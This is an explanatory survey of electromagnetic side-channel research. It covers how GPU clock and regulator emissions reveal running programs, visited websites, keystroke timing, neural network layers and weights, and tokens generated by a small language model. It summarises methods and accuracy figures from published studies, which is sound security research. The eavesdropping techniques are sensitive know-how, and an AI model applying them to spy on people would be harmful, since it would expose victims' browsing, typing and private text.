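# Electromagnetic leakage from computing hardware: inferring which tasks run, including language model inference

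## How a working processor gives away what it is doing

An electromagnetic side channel is information about a computation carried by the electric and magnetic fields that computing hardware gives off unintentionally. The currents inside every processor, memory chip and power converter produce these fields, and both the currents and the fields vary with the work being done. Someone with a receiver near the machine can sometimes use the fields to work out which program is running, how a neural network is built, or what text the machine is handling. They can do this without logging in to the machine, installing software on it or watching its network traffic. Government agencies limit unintended emissions because these can interfere with radio services. Manufacturers reduce the emissions as far as they can, but according to *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks and Discussion on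 their Case-Progressing Potential* (2019), they cannot avoid them entirely.

Armed forces knew of the effect long before anyone published on it, and Markettos (2011), in *Active electromagnetic attacks on secure hardware*, writes that its military history, under the name TEMPEST, spans almost the whole of the twentieth century. In 1985 Wim van Eck publicly demonstrated, with equipment that anyone could buy, that a receiver could pick up the emissions of a computer display and reconstruct the picture. Cryptographers came to the subject through power consumption. In 1999 Kocher, Jaffe and Jun showed how to extract secret keys from the power that a chip draws while it encrypts. Gandolfi, Mourtel and Olivier published an electromagnetic version of this analysis in 2001, as did Quisquater and Samyde. A year later Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, in *The EM Side–Channel(s)*, systematically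 investigated where the signals come from and what each of them contains. Batina and colleagues applied the method to neural networks in 2019. In October 2026 Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recovered words that a language model was generating on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer.

### Why the current varies

Almost all digital chips use a circuit style called CMOS, in which transistors ideally draw current only while they change state. Each wire on the chip, together with the transistor inputs it feeds, behaves as a tiny capacitor. To move a wire from 0 to 1, the supply has to push a charge onto it equal to its capacitance times the supply voltage. To move it back, the circuit drains that charge to ground. A wire that keeps its value draws, ideally, nothing. Adding this up over the chip gives the formula that Luo, Duan and colleagues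 (2022), in *NNReArch*, use for the current at a given moment:

I = C · V · f · D / 2

Here C is the capacitance of the wires in use, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and D the switching rate, roughly the share of those wires that change state in a clock cycle. The formula divides by two because only half of the changes are from low to high voltage, and only those draw charge from the supply. With illustrative values of 100 nanofarads, 1 volt, 2.5 gigahertz and a tenth of the wires switching per cycle, the current is 12.5 amperes. If the next stage of the program makes a fifth of the wires switch, the current doubles to 25 amperes.

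The program affects every term. A matrix multiplication uses different parts of the chip from a memory copy, which changes C, and a heavy workload can lead the chip's power management to raise V and f. D is the only term that also depends on the data. If a register holds 0000, writing 1111 flips four bits, while writing 0001 flips one. The chip therefore draws slightly different currents when it runs the same instruction on different numbers. Changing the task has a much larger effect, because it can switch whole blocks of the chip on or off, while changing the data alters only some of a great many bit flips. This is the main reason an observer can recognise a task far more easily than read a value.

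A changing current creates a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in any nearby loop of wire. A basic magnetic probe is little more than such a loop. Measuring the current directly at the power supply gives only a single total for the whole device. Agrawal and colleagues point out that fields carry more information, because each active component produces its own emissions and also disturbs those of its neighbours, so one sensor can pick up several signals with different content.

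### Near field and far field

How far a signal reaches depends on which part of the field the receiver picks up. Close to a small source, in the near field, most of the field's energy stays around the conductor, flowing out and back with every cycle. Here the magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance, so a probe twice as far away receives an eighth of the amplitude. Further out, in the far field, the signal is a radio wave, whose amplitude only halves when the distance doubles. The near field also varies over short distances, so a probe a millimetre across can separate signals from different corners of a chip, whereas an antenna some metres away receives them all mixed together.

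Engineers use two formulas for the boundary between the near field and the far field. At a distance of λ/2π, where λ is the wavelength, the quickly fading parts of a small source's field have shrunk to the size of the radiating part. Beyond 2D²/λ, where D is the source's largest dimension, waves from its middle and its edge arrive within a sixteenth of a wavelength of each other. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, apply the second formula to a graphics processor with a chip 2.5 cm across and a clock of 2,565 MHz. The wavelength is about 12 cm, so by this formula the far field begins about 1 cm from the chip. The first formula gives about 1.9 cm, which is the safer figure here because 2D²/λ suits sources that are large compared with the wavelength, and this chip is only a fifth of a wavelength across. Agrawal and colleagues use a looser rule and count everything within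 one wavelength as near field, which for this chip would mean 12 cm.

All of these figures depend on the chip itself being the source of the radiation, and Horvath and colleagues concede that it may not be. Current leaves the chip through the circuit board, and any long conductor that picks up part of it can act as an antenna. For a board 30 cm long, about the length of a large graphics card, the far-field boundary 2D²/λ is about 1.5 metres, which is beyond both antenna positions that Horvath and colleagues used (25 cm and 100 cm). Cables extend the source further and also conduct signals. Agrawal and colleagues extracted a signal from a smart card's power line that showed individual rounds of an encryption. Frequency matters as much as size. A power converter that switches at 315 kHz emits at a wavelength of about 950 metres, so any receiver within 150 metres is in its near field at that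 frequency. The distance in metres is therefore more reliable than a paper's description of its attack as "far-field".

### Clocks, power converters and memory as carriers

The current bursts described so far radiate directly, but they spread over a wide band of frequencies and stronger signals easily drown them. Most work at a distance uses something else. A computer contains many strong, steady, periodic signals, and nearby circuits disturb them. A clock whose emission grows and shrinks with the activity around it works like an AM radio station, with the clock as carrier and the activity as programme. Horvath and colleagues write the signal as

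s(t) = A(t) · cos(2πft + φ)

where f is the carrier's frequency, φ its phase and A(t) the slowly varying strength that an eavesdropper wants. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, describe the emission of a graphics card that is running a neural network in the same way, as a carrier multiplied by the network's activity. A receiver tuned to f recovers A(t) and discards the rest of the spectrum.

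Agrawal and colleagues showed the advantage of tuning to a modulated carrier by testing a smart card that ran a loop of 13 clock cycles. The signal of interest was at least ten times weaker than the interference in the direct emissions, and the loop showed up only when they plotted the recording's spectrum on a logarithmic scale. When they left the same probe in place but used a receiver tuned to the 41st multiple of the card's clock frequency, the loop was plainly visible. In another test, with an encryption card inside a server, several modulated carriers at multiples of the 33 MHz bus clock reached as far as 40 feet (about 12 metres).

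In *FASE*, Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015) looked for the parts of an ordinary computer that act as carriers. They wrote a small program that alternates between two activities, such as reading from main memory and reading from the processor's cache. If the program alternates 43,300 times a second, any carrier that responds to the difference between the activities gains side signals 43.3 kHz above and below its own frequency. They then changed the rate in steps of half a kilohertz. Side signals that shifted with the rate had to come from the program, while radio stations and unrelated emissions stayed at the same frequencies. The method found the same kinds of source on a desktop and three laptops.

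Voltage regulators are a strong source of electromagnetic leakage. They convert the 12 volts or more from the power supply or battery to the roughly 1 volt that a chip needs by connecting and disconnecting the input several hundred thousand times a second. When the chip draws more current, the regulator keeps the input connected for a larger part of each cycle, which changes the strength of the emission. Processor cores, the memory controller and memory often have their own regulators with different switching frequencies, so an eavesdropper can follow the power consumption of each separately. The contrast between work and rest is even sharper with laptop regulators. *A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers by Exploiting Electromagnetic Emanations* (Sehatbakhsh, Yilmaz and colleagues) explains that a regulator under light load typically skips some switching cycles to save energy,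 which weakens its emission.

Memory produces two more carriers. One comes from its clock, which drives more switching when data moves and so emits more strongly. The other comes from refresh, the regular rewriting that keeps memory cells from losing their contents. The standard specifies a refresh every 7.8 microseconds on average, which produces a signal at 128 kHz and its multiples. This signal weakens as the memory gets busier, because heavy traffic makes the controller postpone some refreshes, so they become less regular. Callan and colleagues could not prove this explanation conclusively, but the timing fits it closely.

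The processor's own clock is a poor carrier by comparison. Callan and colleagues received it only weakly and saw no change in it when the processor's activity changed. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues tested graphics cards for *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2022) and could hardly detect the core clock, while the memory clock stood out. Horvath and colleagues also measured much stronger radiation at the memory's frequency, but they tuned to the core clock because they wanted to recover individual numbers and the core clock is more closely tied to the arithmetic. An eavesdropper therefore has to choose between a strong signal about memory traffic and a faint one about the calculation itself.

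Activity can also disturb properties of a carrier other than its amplitude. Agrawal and colleagues switched on the smart card's variable internal clock, which the manufacturer had added to protect against power analysis. They found that the average speed of the loop depended on the last bit of a byte that the program loaded, but not on its other bits. *PhaseSCA* reports recovering a complete encryption key from shifts in a carrier's phase.

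### Spread clocks and changing speeds

Two features of modern hardware alter these carriers, and neither has much to do with security. The first is spread-spectrum clocking, a small deliberate variation of a clock's frequency. Manufacturers use it because interference rules limit how much energy a device may emit at any one frequency above 30 MHz, and memory clocks are strong enough to exceed that limit. A 333 MHz memory clock might sweep between 332 and 333 MHz and back every 100 microseconds. It then spends little time at each frequency, which lowers its average level there but leaves the total power unchanged. Because the sweep is predictable, a receiver can follow it and use the full strength of the signal, and Callan and colleagues conclude that the technique does not prevent leakage. It does make the carrier harder to recognise by eye in a spectrum.

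Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) saves energy by automatically adjusting a chip's voltage and clock speed to suit its workload. The current grows with both frequency and voltage, and power is current times voltage, so power grows with the frequency and the square of the voltage. Halving the clock speed and lowering the voltage by a fifth therefore cuts power to about a third. Whenever the load changes enough, the clock signal disappears from one frequency and appears at another. An observer can easily receive this signal and use it as a coarse record of the workload.

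Sehatbakhsh and colleagues tested how much power management contributed to the signals they received from laptops. They ran a program that alternated between work and sleep, and watched the regulator's emission rise and fall with it. Modern processors save power in two ways, by scaling voltage and frequency during work and by shutting down idle units. Disabling either one alone made little difference. With both disabled, the emission became stronger and stayed on continuously, whatever the program did. This is good evidence that power management caused the alternation in this case. A machine without power management may still emit useful signals, since its other carriers still respond to activity.

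### Four things an observer may learn

A recording of the emitted signal over time, called a trace, can serve different purposes. The easiest is recognising which program is running, because programs differ in when they work, for how long and with how much memory traffic, and these differences last for milliseconds or seconds. A loop that repeats at a steady rate also helps by adding a spike to the signal's spectrum. In *Spectral Profiling*, Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues (2016) used these spikes to determine which part of a program was executing and when, without changing anything on the machine.

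A trace can also reveal a neural network's architecture, meaning the types, order and sizes of its layers. Each layer is a burst of similar operations whose length depends on the layer's size, so boundaries between layers can show up as steps in the trace. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used a single trace from a probe above the chip of a small NVIDIA computer to identify which of fifteen well-known image-recognition networks was running. They assumed in advance that it was one of the fifteen, and reconstructing an unfamiliar network layer by layer is a larger task.

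Data and text are harder still to infer. A network with a fixed design performs nearly the same operations in the same order whatever its input, so the large differences between programs disappear and only the small, data-dependent part of D remains. Researchers can measure how small such a signal is. For example, *A Practical Methodology for Measuring the Side-Channel Signal Available to the Attacker* (Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic, 2014) defines a measure of how much signal an observer gains when a program executes one instruction in place of another.

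Attackers usually recover a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, last. Each weight has to be read from the same faint data-dependent signal, and there are a great many of them. A key for the common AES encryption standard has 128 to 256 bits, while a billion 16-bit weights have 16 billion. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) add in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that the leakage of weights can vary with the layer, the architecture and the input. Xiao and colleagues note that the attacker also has to know the architecture first. The usual method, which correlates the signal with predictions for every possible value of a weight, requires known inputs too.

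Text is an easier target than weights because there are only a few possibilities at each step. Weights do have the advantage of staying the same from run to run, so an observer can average over millions of traces, whereas a private sentence may pass through the machine only once.

### How a language model produces its signal

A language model reads and generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Alhalawani et al. and Horvath et al. both studied Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so identifying one takes about 17 bits.

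The work falls into two phases. In prefill the model processes the whole prompt at once, stores intermediate results that it will need again, and computes the first token of its answer. In decode it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, adding each to the text before it computes the next. Every one of these steps is a complete pass through the network. In Llama 3.2 1B the pass begins by looking up the list of numbers that represents the latest token, continues through 16 similar blocks of layers, and ends with a vector of 2,048 numbers, the hidden state, which summarises the text so far. The output layer, or LM head, then multiplies this vector h by a large matrix W:

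z = W · h

The result z holds one score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses the probabilities to pick the next token. For this model, the multiplication involves about 263 million weights.

Decode repeats the same layers in the same order for each token, so the emission repeats too. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded a trace with one large section for prefill followed by four smaller, similar sections for decode, which corresponds to an answer of five tokens. They could make out the 16 blocks of layers within the recording of a single token, followed by the output layer.

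An eavesdropper can use this regularity in two ways. They can count the repetitions to find the length of the answer without knowing its content. And because the output layer comes at the same point in every pass, they know where in the trace to look for differences that depend on the text. The matrix W is the same in every pass (and public if the model is openly released), so these differences come from the hidden state. This vector carries information about the next token and, because the model computes it from all the preceding text, about the prompt too.

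### Profiling, and testing for a leak

Attackers can't read words from a trace by eye, so they generally begin with profiling. They run known tasks on a device they control, record the traces, and label each one with the correct answer. They then use these traces to train a statistical model, usually a neural network, and later apply it to traces from the target.

Profiling assumes that the attacker's device and the victim's behave alike. Zhan and colleagues assume the attacker can obtain the same type of graphics card as the victim's, which is realistic for a consumer product. But even two cards of the same type will differ slightly, and so will the position of the probe or antenna. Horváth and colleagues used the same board for profiling and for the attack in their experiment with fifteen networks, so the accuracy they measured is an upper estimate of what an attacker would achieve on somebody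 else's machine.

Before building any such model, researchers often check whether the traces contain usable information at all. The standard check is test vector leakage assessment, or TVLA. The experimenter records two sets of traces that differ in one respect, for instance a fixed input in one set and random inputs in the other, and at every moment of the recording compares the two averages by means of Welch's t-statistic:

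t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average signal at that moment, s² is its variance, and n is the number of traces in the set. By convention, an absolute value above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak.

A t value above 4.5 is weaker evidence than it may sound. The value of t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so with enough traces the test will detect a difference far too small for any practical attack. Long traces also produce false positives, because t exceeds 4.5 by chance at about one sample in 147,000 when there is no leak. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded some 11 million samples for each run of the output layer, so about 75 should exceed the threshold by chance. They report values consistently above the threshold, which is harder to attribute to chance than a few isolated peaks would be.

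## Recognising programs and web pages from a graphics card's memory clock

Opening a program or a web page gives a desktop computer's graphics card a burst of work, and the card changes its clock speeds in response. Zhan and colleagues found that a receiver several metres away can pick up these changes, and that their timing differs enough between tasks to identify them. They assume the attacker is someone like a colleague in the next cubicle or a neighbour in the next flat, who never touches the victim's computer. They also assume the victim uses a desktop with a separate AMD or NVIDIA graphics card and default driver settings.

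### How a workload becomes a signature

As its load changes, a graphics card with DVFS switches between a few performance levels, each with its own voltage and clock speeds. Within a level, the core clock may vary, but the memory clock usually stays at one frequency. On AMD's Radeon RX 580, for example, the memory clock runs at 600, 2,000 or 4,000 MHz.

Each change of level shows up in the radio spectrum. Zhan and colleagues detected almost no energy around 2,000 MHz while the RX 580's memory ran at 600 or 4,000 MHz. When they set it to 2,000 MHz, a clear signal appeared in the band just below that frequency, where spread-spectrum clocking distributes the clock's energy. A receiver tuned only to this band therefore gives an on-off record of when the card is at that level. Following a single level was enough. They chose the second-lowest because light tasks reach it more often than the higher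 levels, and because it stood out from the noise better than the lowest.

In their first example, they launched the browsers Chrome and Firefox and the word processor LibreOffice Writer on a Linux machine with an RX 580. Over about four seconds, each program produced its own sequence of on and off periods in the emission, which repeated every time they launched it. To confirm the cause, they also read the memory clock's frequency from AMD's driver. While Chrome was launching, the times when the clock ran at 2,000 MHz closely matched the peaks in the emission. This is good evidence that the memory clock produces the pattern, but it doesn't show how well an observer could tell programs apart in general. They illustrated only three programs and gave no error rate for them, and their accuracy figures all come from web pages.

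An attacker who doesn't know which card the victim has can also narrow down the model by monitoring all the possible memory frequencies and noting which ones appear. This doesn't always identify a single model, because some cards, such as the Radeon RX 5600 XT and RX 5700 XT in the experiment, have identical memory frequencies.

### Distance and walls

Zhan and colleagues tested six cards released between 2016 and 2021, three from AMD and three from NVIDIA. They counted a signal as received if its power, after processing, was at least five times that of the noise. With the computer in a case with a translucent side panel, they could receive every card's signal from more than 3 metres away in almost every direction. An all-metal case weakened the signals on some sides, but they could still receive each card's signal from 3 metres or more in many other directions. They received several signals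 at 6 metres, the longest distance their office allowed, so the maximum range may be longer.

Spread-spectrum clocking accounts for part of this range. It splits the clock's emission into more than a hundred weak, equally spaced lines. Software can recover a strong signal by adding the lines together, because noise lacks this spacing. In one test with an RX 5700 XT in the metal case 6 metres away, a plot of the raw spectrum showed nothing recognisable, but the summed signal clearly showed the card switching levels. The same method separated two RX 580 cards less than a metre apart. Their clocks differed by 12.6 kHz, about six parts in a million, which was enough to produce two independent traces. An office full of similar computers is therefore less of an obstacle than it might seem, although this test used only two cards.

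A plaster wall 15 cm thick reduced the signal by at most 1.3 decibels, or 14% of its amplitude. A concrete wall of about the same thickness reduced it by 4.3 to 8.6 decibels, depending on the card. The largest loss is equivalent to moving the antenna 2.7 times as far away in open space. Zhan and colleagues measured only signal strength through the walls, with the antenna a metre from the computer. They ran the website tests without a wall, so their claim that the attack works through walls is an inference from these modest losses.

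### Recognising web pages

A browser typically divides a page into tiles, turns each tile into an image and assembles the images on the screen. The graphics card does much of this work, and pages with different designs load it at different times. Even small details affect the emission. The cursor in Google's search box blinks every 600 milliseconds, and each blink makes the card redraw part of the page, so the emission peaks at the same interval. Amazon's home page produced a peak about every five seconds, when its advertising pictures changed.

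Other open tabs did not disturb the signal, because Chrome and Firefox send only the visible tab's work to the card. The size of the browser window does affect the signal, as do extensions such as ad blockers, which change what the card has to draw. Zhan and colleagues installed no extensions.

For the main experiment, the researchers used a script to open 50 popular websites in Chrome, starting each visit from a blank page. At every antenna position, they recorded 50 visits per site and eight seconds of emission per visit. In the nearby test, they trained a neural network on recordings from four positions, half a metre and one metre from the computer, and tested it on recordings from four positions at the same distances but in other directions. Random guessing among the 50 sites would be right 2% of the time.

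| Card | Released | System in website test | Correct site out of 50, at 0.5 to 1 m | Shortest readable gap between keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 580 | 2017 | Linux | 85.3% | 150 ms |
| AMD RX 5600 XT | 2020 | Linux | 83.8% | not readable |
| AMD RX 5700 XT | 2019 | Linux | 74.6% | not readable |
| NVIDIA GTX 1080 | 2016 | Linux | 79.0% | 50 ms |
| NVIDIA GTX 1650 | 2019 | Windows | 82.9% | 70 ms |
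| NVIDIA RTX 3060 | 2021 | Linux | 71.1% | 30 ms |
| NVIDIA RTX 3060 | 2021 | Windows | 63.9% | 30 ms |

Training on all the nearby positions except the one under test raised the averages to between 77.2% and 93.0%. These higher figures are arguably more realistic, because an attacker can train on as many positions as they like.

Zhan and colleagues tested two cards at longer distances. Accuracy for the GTX 1650, in the case with the translucent panel, was 95.4% at 3 metres and 93.2% at 6 metres, which is the paper's headline result. For the RX 580, in the metal case, it was 80.1% and 78.3%. The GTX 1650 did better at 6 metres than in the earlier test at 1 metre, where accuracy was 85.4%. Zhan and colleagues suspect that another part of the card emits a short-range signal that interferes, and traces recorded at 1 metre did show spikes that were absent at 3 metres. The training data probably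 matter as well. When they trained on the distant recordings together with two sets from 1 metre, accuracy at the original 1-metre position rose to 94.8%, so the close-range signal is evidently usable.

The method depends heavily on the victim's operating system. A model trained on an RTX 3060 under Linux was only 4.3% accurate on the same card under Windows, and a model trained under Windows was 5.6% accurate under Linux. Training on data from both systems raised accuracy to 64.1%. Changing the card reduced accuracy less. A model trained on an RX 5600 XT recognised 63.3% of visits on an RX 5700 XT, and a model trained on the RX 5700 XT recognised 50.6% on the RX 5600 XT.

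None of the AMD cards gave usable website signals under Windows, because their memory clocks seldom changed level when a page opened. Zhan and colleagues attributed this to the driver and did not investigate further. This is a large exception, because most desktop computers with AMD cards run Windows.

### Why a fixed list is easier

All of these figures come from a closed-world test, in which the victim visits only sites on the attacker's list. The classifier picks the best match among 50 candidates, so even a poor match can be correct if the other 49 are worse. In an open-world test, the victim may also visit sites that the attacker has never recorded, and the classifier has to reject these. Zhan and colleagues left this test for later.

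Rejecting unknown pages is difficult partly because there are so many that some will resemble a listed page by accident. Rejection also has to be extremely reliable, because visits to listed sites are usually rare. Suppose someone loads 10,000 pages, 100 of them from listed sites. An attack that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will produce 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. About two in three alarms are then wrong, even though both error rates seem small.

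Researchers have studied the problem in most depth for Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit. The attacker there watches encrypted traffic, which carries far more detail than the on-off record of a clock. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) used real Tor traffic for the unknown pages. Its best attack caught 92.2% of visits to watched sites, and 95.6% of its alarms were correct. These results assume that about one visit in eleven goes to a watched site. An earlier study by Cherubin and colleagues, also on real Tor traffic, had found such attacks effective only for small sets of sites. Shadbeh and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the earlier attacker's training data, which identified only the domain and not the individual page.

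Some open-world tests include a far smaller share of unknown pages than an attacker would face in practice. *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel* (2018), which uses a processor's cache, adds 5,000 pages seen once each to the recordings of 100 known sites. Unknown pages make up only a third of the data, so a classifier that always answers "unknown" scores 33.3%. With a similar design, *Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0* (2021) reports scores of 80% and 61% for two attacks in the open world, against 70% and 48% in the closed one. It concludes that the attacks work equally well in both settings, but the small share of unknown pages makes this weaker evidence about everyday browsing than it seems.

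The question is still open for graphics-card emissions. In *EMMasker* (2024), Aldeen, Liang and colleagues repeated the website attack on a GTX 1650 to test a defence. They again used a fixed list, this time of only five sites, and reached 81.03% accuracy. This confirms that the signal exists, though the confirmation is not fully independent because two of them had also worked on the original study. Zhan and colleagues had reached about the same accuracy at close range with ten times as many sites, so the result depends a good deal on the set-up.

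### Timing keystrokes

Typing a letter into a box on a web page makes the browser redraw that part of the page, and on some cards this is enough to change the performance level. Zhan and colleagues first had a script type "a", "b" and "c" into Google's search box with pauses of 200, 350 and 500 milliseconds, and the peaks in the emission matched this timing. They then asked three people to type "username" and "password" quickly on Facebook's login page. They show a trace from the fastest typist, recorded on an RTX 3060, with a separate peak for each of the 17 keystrokes, including the tab between the two words.

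Zhan and colleagues found no information in the signal about which key the person had pressed. The signal does show how many characters a password has, and earlier work by others used the time between keystrokes to narrow down what someone had typed. Zhan and colleagues did not try to recover text from these timings. They identified the keystrokes by eye, and expect the method to work poorly on pages full of animation. Login pages are usually plain, which helps the attacker.

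The faster a card returns to its lower level, the closer together two keystrokes can be and still be told apart. On the RTX 3060, the attack could separate scripted keystrokes 30 milliseconds apart, and it did equally well on two other NVIDIA cards, an RTX 2060 Super and an RTX 2080. The RX 580 stays longer at the second-lowest level, so keystrokes need to be about 150 milliseconds apart. Six of the 16 gaps in the fast typist's trace were shorter than that, so some of the keystrokes would have merged on an RX 580. On the RX 5600 XT and RX 5700 XT, typing seldom changed the level, and the attack failed.

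### What happens with DVFS switched off

Holding the card at one level removes the on-off signature, but a low level slows the card and a high level wastes energy. On NVIDIA cards, it also creates a new leak. NVIDIA's driver lets users fix the card only at the highest level, and when Zhan and colleagues did this, another strong carrier appeared at an eighth of the memory's data rate. This carrier stays on, but its amplitude rises and falls with the amount of data moving in and out of memory. They suspect that it comes from a clock in the memory system, but they did not find the source.

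The new signal was more useful to an attacker than the old one. On the RTX 3060 under Windows, website recognition rose from 63.9% to 89.1% with the same 50 sites and antenna positions. Keystrokes became distinguishable at 20 milliseconds on all three NVIDIA cards. This is probably because memory traffic also shows what happens within each burst of work, while a change of level shows only that the load has crossed some threshold. Two pages that load the card at similar times therefore look alike from level changes alone.

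Zhan and colleagues found no such carrier on the AMD cards, whose driver can lock the card at any of the levels. On those cards, switching DVFS off removes the only leak they found, though they caution there may be others. The new carrier did not appear on the NVIDIA cards either when they ran with default settings, so most users would be exposed to the weaker of the two leaks.

They reported their findings to both manufacturers. NVIDIA replied that it is "continually investigating ways to minimize board emissions" and would consider the findings. AMD's engineers reviewed the issue, and the company answered that "no effective mitigations or fixes have been identified".

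### Newer cards and other components

The newest card in the original experiment dates from January 2021. Xiao and colleagues have since shown that NVIDIA's RTX 4060 and 4060 Ti, along with three cards of the previous generation, still emit informative signals that a receiver can pick up metres away. They measured the strength of the signal while the card ran neural networks, and deliberately avoided "binary-like DVFS patterns", so their results don't show whether opening a web page on a newer card still produces the on-off signature. It probably does where the driver still switches memory levels under light load, but the AMD cards' behaviour under Windows shows that this can depend on the driver as much as on the hardware.

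Zhan and colleagues saw their amplitude-modulated carrier only on cards with a fixed level, which makes the results of Xiao and colleagues slightly puzzling. The two groups listened at different frequencies and may have received different signals. A card running a neural network may also stay at its highest level throughout, which would have much the same effect as fixing it there.

Researchers have also looked for this kind of information elsewhere in the computer. In *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) built a device that plugs into an HDMI or USB port and measures its power. From these measurements they could recognise graphics card activities such as video rendering and neural network computations. The attacker has to reach the machine once to plant the device, but doesn't need to receive a radio signal. *What's Your NIC Whispering?*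 (2026) examines emissions from network cards and aims to recognise hostile network activity from outside the machine. Other groups use emissions to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

*A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) lists a system that inferred application behaviour from a processor's emissions with 98.6% accuracy, and describes it as a covert channel. That term normally means that software on the machine is sending a signal on purpose. If that is the case here, the result is not comparable with accuracy figures for an eavesdropper who only listens.

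## Reading a neural network's layers from the magnetic field of a power cable

Companies often keep a neural network's architecture secret because finding a good one takes a lot of expensive trial and error. To reconstruct an unfamiliar architecture from a trace, an eavesdropper has to work out the type and size of each layer. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) did this for small networks on microcontrollers, the simple chips found in wearables and smart home devices.

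### Counting neurons on a microcontroller

Each layer of a neural network is made up of units called neurons, which multiply their inputs by weights, add up the products and pass the sum through a simple formula called an activation function. A microcontroller performs these operations one at a time. Multiplications and activation functions leave different patterns in the trace, so Batina and colleagues could count the neurons by eye. They used a probe close to the chip and opened the chip's package to get a clearer signal.

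Each activation function could be identified by how long it took to run. On an 8-bit chip, the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds, while sigmoid averaged 189. Tanh averaged 185, but its fastest runs took 52 microseconds, compared with 152 for sigmoid.

To find the weights, the researchers used the usual method of feeding in known inputs and comparing the signal with predictions for every possible value of a weight. They based each prediction on the number of 1s in the binary form of the product of the weight and the input. They used the same test to find where one layer ended and the next began, which is hard to see by eye because neurons in different layers look alike. Neurons in the first layer multiply the network's inputs and those in the second multiply the first layer's outputs, so the researchers tried both assumptions and kept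 the one that fitted the signal better.

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) applied the method to larger networks. One had four hidden layers of 200 neurons and recognised handwritten digits with 98.16% accuracy, and the recovered copy reached 98.15%. Recovering a seven-layer image-recognition network took about 50,000 traces, and the copy was 78.11% accurate, against 78.47% for the original. Small errors in the recovered weights barely affect accuracy, whereas every bit of a cryptographic key has to be right.

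This work showed that emissions can reveal a whole network, including its weights, and that the effort grows only linearly with the network's size. But the method relied on observing multiplications one at a time.

### Why layers show up on a graphics card

A graphics card performs thousands of multiplications at once, so individual neurons can't be distinguished in the trace. The layers are still visible because each one needs the previous layer's output. Software typically runs each step of a layer, such as the multiplications or the activation function, as a separate program across the card's many cores. All the cores have to finish one step before the next can begin, and the card draws much less current while it waits. A trace therefore consists of stretches of activity with sharp drops between them. The stretches differ in strength, shape and length because each kind of step uses the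 card's circuits differently.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recorded this pattern from a graphics card's power cable. A $3 sensor placed within millimetres of the cable measured its magnetic field 47,000 times a second, or once every 21 microseconds. A graphics card completes tens of thousands of clock cycles between readings, but many steps of a network last longer than the gap between them.

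Capacitors on the card smooth out the fastest changes in current before they reach the cable, so such a slow sensor misses less than it otherwise would. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a much faster probe to measure the current in the power cable of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre processor. They found that the signals from AI workloads lay mostly below about 20 kHz, and the slower sensor's 47,000 readings a second are just enough to capture those frequencies.

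Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the type and size of each operation, but not noticeably on the values it processed. An attacker therefore needs to know the dimensions of the network's inputs, but not their contents. The attacker must also submit a large enough batch of inputs to keep the card busy, typically 64 to 96 images for networks that classify photographs. A larger batch strengthens the signal by putting more cores to work, but once all of them are busy, it only makes each step longer.

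### From the trace to a design

For profiling, the attacker uses their own card, where software can log when each step starts and ends. Maia and colleagues recorded 500 networks with 70,933 steps. Some were variants of VGG and ResNet, two families of image-recognition networks, and others had random designs. The log and the sensor ran on separate clocks, so the researchers began each recording with a short burst of heavy work and used the resulting spike to align the two.

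With these recordings, the researchers trained a neural network to label every reading with the type of step that produced it. It takes into account the readings before and after, which helps because some steps usually follow others. A clean-up stage then merges neighbouring stretches of the same type and removes impossible sequences, such as an activation function that lasts longer than the convolution before it. (A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image.)

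Additional networks estimate each layer's size and other settings. They take as input the duration of the layer's main stretch of the signal and its average strength in successive windows, plus the same measurements for the next stretch. The second stretch helps because an activation function processes every number in the layer's output, so the time it takes reflects the output's size.

These estimates contain errors, and a network whose layers don't fit together can't run at all. The last stage therefore looks for the set of whole numbers x that stays closest to the estimates x*, by minimising

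Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

The output of each layer must have the same size as the input of the next, and the first layer must fit the known input. For a convolution, the sizes must also satisfy a formula, which in the usual case is

s_out = ⌊(s_in + 2p − k) / a⌋ + 1

Here s_in and s_out are the widths of the image before and after the layer, k is the width of the kernel, p is the padding added at each edge, a is the distance the kernel moves at each step, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the first layer receives images 32 pixels wide, and the estimates for it are k = 3, p = 1 and a = 1. The formula then gives an output width of 32. If the initial estimates were 31 for this output and 33 for the next layer's input, the calculation changes both to 32.

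### How accurate the reconstructions were

The table gives the share of readings of each type that the classifier labelled correctly. For the GTX 1080, Maia and colleagues trained the classifier on one card and tested it on another GTX 1080 in a different computer.

| Type of step | Titan V | Second GTX 1080 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Recurrent layer | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Fully connected layer | 79.6% | 96.9% |
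| Batch normalisation (rescales values) | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| Max pooling (shrinks the image) | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| ReLU activation | 96.7% | 85.9% |
| Sigmoid activation | 51.1% | 80.1% |
| Tanh activation | 55.7% | 38.4% |
| All readings | 96.7% | 94.5% |

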